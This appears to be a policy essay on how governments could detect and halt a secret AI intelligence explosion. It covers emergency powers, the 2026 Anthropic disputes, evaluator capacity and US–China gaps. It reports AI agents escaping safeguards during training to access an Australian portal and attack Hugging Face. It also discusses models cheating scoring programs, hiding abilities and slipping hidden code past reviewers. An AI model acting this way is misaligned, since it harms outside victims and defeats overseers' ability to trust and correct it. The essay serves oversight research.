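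Such a law could resemble the rules for failing banks. American regulators often close a failing bank on a Friday and reopen it under new control on Monday. They can do this because Congress has already decided when they may step in, who takes charge and what the owners can claim afterwards. Congress could write similar rules for an AI lab, with an expiry date for each order and an automatic court hearing. Chan and colleagues' warning about badly designed emergency powers applies here, because a president could use a vague law to close a lab he disliked.

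### What state laws add

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. The law is unusual in covering models that developers may never release to the public.

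Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An intelligence explosion in which nobody was hurt and the models seemed honest might not qualify. It could go unreported until the next quarterly summary, and by then research running at ten times the ordinary pace would have made more than two years of ordinary progress.

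California can pass these reports to the federal government, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects employees who work on safety and report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't let the state halt research.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's whistleblower law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, whether or not the danger involves a released product. Few researchers at the leading labs work in Illinois, so the law is more likely to help someone at a branch office than someone directly involved in an intelligence explosion.

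### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has no law aimed at the most advanced AI models, but its general emergency powers are stronger than America's. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations that ban activities and requisition or confiscate property, even without compensation. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

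Ministers could use these powers at Google DeepMind's London offices, whether or not the company had released the model. They would have to show that the emergency threatened serious damage to people, the environment or national security, and that their existing powers were too slow or too weak. Rapid progress alone might not meet that test. The regulations apply only in the United Kingdom, so ministers couldn't use them to shut down a data centre in Texas. Britain can also review foreign investments and some sales of AI technology on security grounds, but only when there is an acquisition to review.

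The European Union's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put general-purpose models on the European market. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a model that a San Francisco company used only for its own research would probably fall outside it. The Commission could still ask about the company's released models, and might learn something about the unreleased one from the answers.

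China's published rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering such services. The state has other ways to reach an unreleased model. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, control over computing power, Communist Party channels and informal instructions, and predicts that Beijing will steer its labs before it considers seizing one. Chinese emergency law also lets officials requisition property, with compensation.

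A Chinese lab would find it much harder than an American one to get a judge to block such an order. Beijing could therefore probably stop a domestic intelligence explosion within hours of deciding to, if it knew where to look. It has little power over a foreign lab. Regulators can block the lab's services inside China, but that would not affect a company that was using its best model only internally.

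## How the United States government acted against Anthropic in 2026

The Trump administration used its powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March it punished the company for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. In June it restricted two new models about a day after hearing of a flaw in one model's safeguards. These disputes are the best evidence of how this government behaves when it is in a hurry and a leading AI company disagrees with it, though neither was about an intelligence explosion.

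### The Pentagon's terms

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

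Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He offered to help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier.

According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would not let a supplier veto lawful military operations.

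Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, gave more specific reasons in court. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, the Pentagon had a serious reason to worry, because a commander may not have time to wait for a company's answer. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Both claims rest on his account, but nobody disputes that Amodei later told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

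### From an ultimatum to a ban in three days

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

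Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Because he chose the designation, no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could be used to force an AI company to remove its limits.

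Agencies began to comply within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and its purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used the company's AI. But the military still relied on Claude and used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

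The government put its reasons in writing later, in a four-page memo from Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March, based on that memo. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had made the risk worse. In court, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it. The day after the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

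### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin ruled for the company early in her case, on 26 March, and again on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The law in her case covers sabotage by "an adversary", and she found no sign that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth's contradictory threats and Michael's friendly email counted against the government.

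The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A court might defer in the same way if officials said an intelligence explosion threatened the country.

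On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by 2–1. The relevant law covers manipulation of a product by "any person" (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas ruled that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

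On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

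Under Katsas's reading, the government could punish a lab for training its systems to refuse illegal orders. This could matter a great deal if someone in the government tried to use those systems to gain power. The Pentagon says it wants only lawful uses, but its officials would be the first to decide what was lawful. If they disagreed with the lab, they could treat the model's refusals as a supply chain risk.

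### A warning on Thursday, an order on Friday

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. It offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy's phone call set off the crackdown. An anonymous source told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

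Senior officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. They said they were first told that Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said that officials first contacted Amodei around noon and that he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later. He then had three calls with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and argued that the flaw was narrow.

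A White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Much of this comes from anonymous people with a reason to blame the other side, so it is hard to know whether a few more hours of talks would have produced a deal.

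Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, though permanent residents were exempt. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

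Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American customers therefore lost access too, although the letter did not require it. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted access for foreigners from every country. The government would have a better case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights than customers who only type in questions, because giving employees the weights probably counts as releasing the technology. An order aimed at a lab's internal work could therefore be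 easier to defend than this one.

Officials issued the order without asking other agencies for a formal review. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What each side said about the flaw

The government had good reason to take Amazon's report seriously. Anthropic itself says Mythos can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards made it reasonable to offer the same underlying model to the public, so officials could not assume that a way around them was harmless.

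Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, according to a Semafor report relayed by Financial Express. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never mentioned it during their talks. On the day Fable was released, an official at Britain's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" towards a much broader way around Fable's safeguards, but SiliconANGLE (2026) found no clear link between that work and the order.

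Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It argued that withdrawing a model for such a flaw would essentially halt new releases if the same standard were applied to every company. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses that Fable had found in Amazon's tests.

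Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the findings should never have led to export controls. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi accepts her assessment but still thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked, and that the White House needs the power to demand this in an emergency. That seems right if officials can quickly reverse a mistake, since a day without a new product does much less harm than a serious cyberattack.

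### How access came back

Anthropic sent people to Washington and spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new safeguard that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the safeguard would also make Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. In its letter, the department said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, including for foreign staff, and Fable came back on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to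 ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power to help test them. It had already been doing some of this voluntarily, but officials still gained better access to future models even though their legal case was doubtful.

### If the model had been secret

A government that discovered an intelligence explosion could probably issue an order as quickly as the United States government did, but correcting a bad order would take much longer. The table assumes that research inside the lab runs at ten times its ordinary pace.

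| Step | Time taken | Ordinary progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From Amazon's warning to the June letter | About 1 day | About 10 days |
| From the June letter to its withdrawal | 18 days | 180 days |
| From the February posts to Lin's first ruling | 27 days | 270 days |
| From the February posts to Lin's August ruling | 181 days | 1,810 days |
| From the February posts to the D.C. Circuit's ruling | 210 days | 2,100 days |

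A rule barring foreign staff from using a model could disrupt a lab's internal research within hours. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, said broad restrictions can split teams that depend on non-citizens and slow work on fixing security flaws. But a lab can look up its employees' nationalities, so it would not have to switch the model off for everyone.

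If many of the people checking the AI systems were foreign, such an order would remove them while American employees kept the systems running. That could be more dangerous than doing nothing if the systems were misaligned.

The June letter allowed American staff to keep using Fable and Mythos inside Anthropic. Anthropic didn't say in either of its two statements whether they did. It said it had suspended access for "all users", which might or might not include its own researchers. The episode therefore can't show how much a nationality rule would slow a lab.

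It also began with a public product, Fable, which Amazon's researchers could test because Anthropic had released it. If a lab kept its best model to itself, the warning would probably have to come from an employee, an outside evaluator or a spy. Lutnick's letter also named two models, so a lab under a similar order could train a successor that the order did not cover. Switching off a public model might even help the lab's research by freeing chips that had been serving customers.

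Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, even though it thought the government was wrong. Its customers could see that the models were gone. A lab with a secret intelligence explosion would have more reason to resist an order and would find it easier to hide its resistance.

The February order stopped agencies from using Anthropic's products, but it wasn't meant to stop research, and the company went on developing new products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed officials on its first Mythos model in April, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Officials had needed the company again within weeks of banning it. If they cut themselves off from a lab during an intelligence explosion, they would lose access to its models when they most needed to understand them.

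## Whether officials could judge what is happening inside the lab

Officials might receive a warning about a secret model as an employee's complaint, a company briefing or an intelligence report, and they would have to find out how much of it was true. Nearly all the evidence would be on the company's computers.

### What they would need to know, and who could tell them

| What officials need to know | Most useful evidence | Who has it |
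|---|---|---|
| How fast research is speeding up | How much computing power the lab needs each month to get the same result | The company, and any evaluators it lets in |
| Whether the gain will last | The same figures over several generations of models, and how long experiments wait for chips | The company, which may not have enough data yet |
| Whether the systems are trustworthy | Tests of the newest model, and records of what it has done inside the lab | The company, and government testers if it gives them the model |
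| Who controls the systems | Access logs, and a list of everyone who can instruct or change the models | The company's security staff, and partly its cloud provider |

Whether the gain will last is the hardest of these to establish in time. In the growth model used by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the second about 3.4. Officials would need nearly eight months of records to compare the two, and a late delivery of chips could explain a difference of one month. A third doubling would make the trend clearer, but by then more than ten of the 17 months in the example would have passed, so officials would have to decide before they had enough data to be sure. They could learn something sooner by asking researchers what is holding them up. If it is a shortage of chips, the acceleration may soon fade.

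To find out who controls the systems, officials may have to rely on records held by the people they suspect. A chief executive who was secretly using the models to gain power could omit the relevant logs from what the company handed over. A cloud provider could show which accounts had used its chips, but not what anyone had asked the models to do. Officials would also want to interview engineers separately and without their managers.

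### What the American and British evaluators can do

Two government bodies have specialists who could help, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff |
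| Budget | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | £66 million a year |
| Access to unreleased models | If developers agree | If developers agree and Washington allows it |
| Legal right to demand access | None of its own | None |

CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the higher figure for this year because it includes half of a two-year government loan. It also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, the basis for the rough headcount above. CAISI's staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment.

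By May 2026 CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ExecutiveGov notes that developers often weakened or removed a model's safeguards first so that testers could see what the model could do without them. But this testing depends on the company handing over the model, and CAISSI can't make anyone act on its findings. Its staff seem to have tested the disputed Anthropic model days before the June order, yet Transformer found little sign that their results affected the decision.

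In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and Senator Ted Budd used his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to question the White House about reports of this. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could get a warning to the president faster, but it would also give his political advisers a chance to soften it.

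A House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has drafted a larger bill, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the net cost of its own expansion plan at up to $84 million.

AISI is much better equipped. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Staff below the senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work there. In October the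 government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

But testing a finished model is different from watching a lab's research. The New York Times says that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) do not receive information about how companies train their best models. AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", so some companies may share more than others. Its access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from the newest American models for a time, and Britain's AI minister announced only on 12 October that AISI's tests had resumed (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

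Britain has the best-funded evaluators of any government, but it still had to ask AI companies about their research. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace of progress worried them, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

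### Why specialists get different answers

METR often measures a model's abilities by its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Testers give the model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If the model succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, and small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot.

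One such choice is how to score attempts in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. If testers count cheating as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70%, and if they exclude the attempts in which it cheated, the rate is 57%. Either of those rates puts the horizon above 16 hours.

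In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not consider the figures robust. A government that had just discovered an intelligence explosion might have to act on numbers like these. Even an accurate time horizon would measure only what the model can do, so officials would still have to work out how much it was speeding up the lab's research.

Test results also depend on how much testers spend. In July AISI warned that cheaper tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This puts a small agency at a serious disadvantage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026 (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). At that rate, OpenAI spends an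 amount equal to CAISI's annual budget in less than three hours. Officials who wanted reliable tests might have to run them on the company's computers, where the company could watch.

Testers can also miss the danger by checking only whether a model got the right answer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly despite making a huge mistake along the way. Only a record of every step would reveal the mistake. Inside a lab, an agent might deliver a real improvement to a training program and hide something in the same code. To find it, people would have to read enormous amounts of work or trust another AI system to read it for them.

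In a letter that Burnham cited on 30 November, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Officials who asked AISI whether a secret and much stronger model was safe should therefore not expect a confident yes.

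### How late the news can arrive

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had got past its safeguards during training opened files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents much sooner, but still only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

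Both incidents had a victim outside the company, who might notice something wrong and complain. An intelligence explosion that stayed inside the lab would have no outside victim, so a government may face longer delays than these. But a company would probably notice a dramatic change in its own research more easily than one agent's activity among millions of tasks.

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency issued guidance on such incidents, with ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The practices include telling the government, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they are voluntary. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that undermine the operator's rules or safeguards. It also defines near misses, as National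 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Neither definition would cover agents that sped up research exactly as their developers intended, or agents that obeyed an executive who was plotting to gain power.

Questioning the labs regularly would close some of this gap. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey the leading labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The answers could stay confidential. Three months is a long time during an intelligence explosion, so the survey would work better if companies also had to report certain changes within days, such as their models taking over most of the research.

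### What a positive test would mean

Even a good test can mislead officials if real intelligence explosions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that officials receive 1,000 alarms and 20 are real. A test that catches 90% of the real cases flags 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, it produces 98 false positives. Only 18 of the 116 positive results are then correct, so an alarm that tests positive has about a 15.5% chance of being real.

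The table shows how a second, equally accurate test would change this. An action is worth taking if its benefit in a real case, divided by its harm in a false alarm, is above the number in the last column.

| Results so far | Real cases | False alarms | Chance it is real | Good-to-harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 980 | 2% | 49 |
| One positive | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 5.4 |
| One positive, then one negative | 1.8 | 88.2 | 2% | 49 |
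| Two positives, independent tests | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | 0.6 |
| Two positives, where half of the first false alarms always repeat | 16.2 | 53.9 | 23% | 3.3 |

If the alarm has a 15.5% chance of being right, officials should take steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. They could preserve the logs, demand records, block large transfers of data and send in outside testers. They could also ask the company to go a week without using its newest model to develop a successor. If the alarm were false, the company would lose a week of that model's help, which seems justified by a roughly one-in-six chance of interrupting something dangerous. Officials could draft a longer pause order and a message to Beijing, but they would have little reason to send either yet. Seizing the company would be reckless when the alarm is much more likely to be false than true, and giving the lab its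 competitors' computers would be equally hard to justify.

A second positive result would raise the probability that the danger is real to 62%, which would make a 60-day pause covering every leading lab reasonable. Officials would still be wrong more than a third of the time, so they should keep preferring measures they can undo. If AI agents had already broken into foreign computers, the victims would deserve a warning regardless of the test results.

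The second test helps this much only if it is independent. Two teams studying the same logs could make the same mistake, and a large delivery of chips could look like better software on both tests. A company's benchmark scores and a cloud provider's records of chip use would be a better pair. If research were running at five times its ordinary pace, the lab would make 35 days of ordinary progress during a week-long second test, which is another reason to keep the newest model off that research while officials wait.

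Nobody knows what share of alarms are real, and the meaning of a positive result depends on that share. If 10% of alarms were real instead of 2%, a single positive result would mean a 50% chance of an explosion. Company reports of large accelerations make a true alarm more plausible than it was a few years ago. Negative results can mislead too, especially if a model hides its abilities. With the test described above, a negative result lowers the chance of an explosion from 2% to 0.2%. But if the test caught only 30% of real cases, a negative result would tell officials very little, lowering the chance only to 1.6%.

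### Building the capacity before it is needed

Winter and Bullock propose preparing now and regulating later if necessary, a plan they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody can predict how. They also assume that a technology with such important military uses will need some oversight. They argue that a programme would be worthwhile even if it had only a 5% chance of helping and otherwise wasted its money.

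Several of their proposals would give officials better evidence about a lab. Companies would report their safety test results and how they protect their model weights. Winter and Bullock say the burden would be tiny, since under a similar rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months. Auditors could later check whether the reports were true. Employees could warn a designated agency about a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. The government would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money, and recruit a "reserve corps" of private experts to call on in an emergency.

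They also want rules that can adapt. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for a model that it then developed into one of the world's best. An agency could update such a threshold much faster than a legislature could. Officials could also write rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a lab's models doing half of its research.

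Some critics want a ban or strict licences now, and see more preparation as more delay. Winter and Bullock answer that governments are bad at predicting technology, and that early rules are hard to change once they turn out to be wrong. Other critics want less government involvement. Adam Thierer would have the government mostly enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself. Winter and Bullock reply that few people would accept that approach to nuclear weapons, and that AI could become as important militarily. They accept that officials with new powers might look for reasons to use them, and want elected politicians to supervise those officials. Dean Ball would rely at least as much on private governance as on government rules. Winter and Bullock agree that private bodies can do much of the work, but think a capable public office still has to supervise them, because no industry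 group can force a reckless company to obey.

Winter and Bullock take most seriously the objection that a government could abuse what it builds. When Washington began considering reviews of new models in May, Platformer reported critics' fears that it would block models it considered "woke" or demand favours from companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that such fears are reasonable. Winter and Bullock therefore do not recommend broader emergency powers. They also suggest that the law let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic is at odds with that suggestion.

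Leaving out emergency powers makes the plan safer, but officials might then understand an intelligence explosion and still lack clear legal authority to stop it. Better evidence would help them persuade a judge or Congress, though probably not within the first few days.

The other weakness is time. Winter and Bullock wrote in their April 2026 essay that institutions take years to build. If an intelligence explosion could start sooner, the government should begin with what it can finish in weeks. It could choose the reserve experts and give them security clearances, and it could ask each lab to agree in advance to give testers its best internal model within a day of a request. AISI's work on Mythos suggests that a prepared team can produce useful findings in under a week once it has the model.

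## How fear of a rival's progress changes the choice

The choice between a pause and a sprint might depend on whether a Chinese lab was two or ten months behind. American officials could send people into an American lab, but they would have to judge the Chinese lab from its published models and whatever spies could learn.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers usually measure the gap by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, then counting the months between their release dates. Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. It is rough because OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, while Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models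 at four months on average since January.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to long tests like this one because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

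American officials have reached similar estimates. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model is about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as good at cybersecurity as a Claude model released four months earlier. NIST put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the newest frontier models.

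The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. Every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on three sets of advanced school mathematics problems, so those tests show almost no gap. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence as saying in October that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Nobody can convert that percentage into a lead in months.

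The most recent estimates are longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the general gap could grow to nine months. Washington had made it harder for Chinese labs to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American labs had made it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. The nine-month figure is a trade-press projection, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

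### What release dates leave out

None of these estimates covers secret internal work, because testers need a model they can use. The real American lead depends on how long each side uses a model before releasing it. Suppose Chinese releases come four months after American releases of similar ability. If the American lab uses each model internally for three months first and the Chinese lab does so for one, the real lead is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. If the Chinese lab instead waits eight months, the lead is 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, which means China is a month ahead.

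Secrecy can also lengthen a lead. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese labs have made much of their progress by distilling American models, though several of those labs deny it. A lab can't distil a model it has no access to. If the belief is right, the Chinese labs' released models make them look closer to the American frontier than their own research could take them.

A government that found an intelligence explosion at home might see no sign of one in China. That could mean China is far behind or that it is hiding its progress well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the race to AGI into four phases, including one in which a single country is on the verge of AGI. It warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI's arrival.

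Better measurements might not settle the matter. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had consistently trailed in evaluations over the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or might be winning. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. China's new power stations, for example, would help a lab only if it also had the chips and the people to use the electricity.

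Officials have some reason to plan for a hidden rival, but they need to say how likely they think one is. Otherwise, the mere possibility of one could make any lead seem too small.

### When both countries choose to hurry

People often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the comparison. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when the comparison holds.

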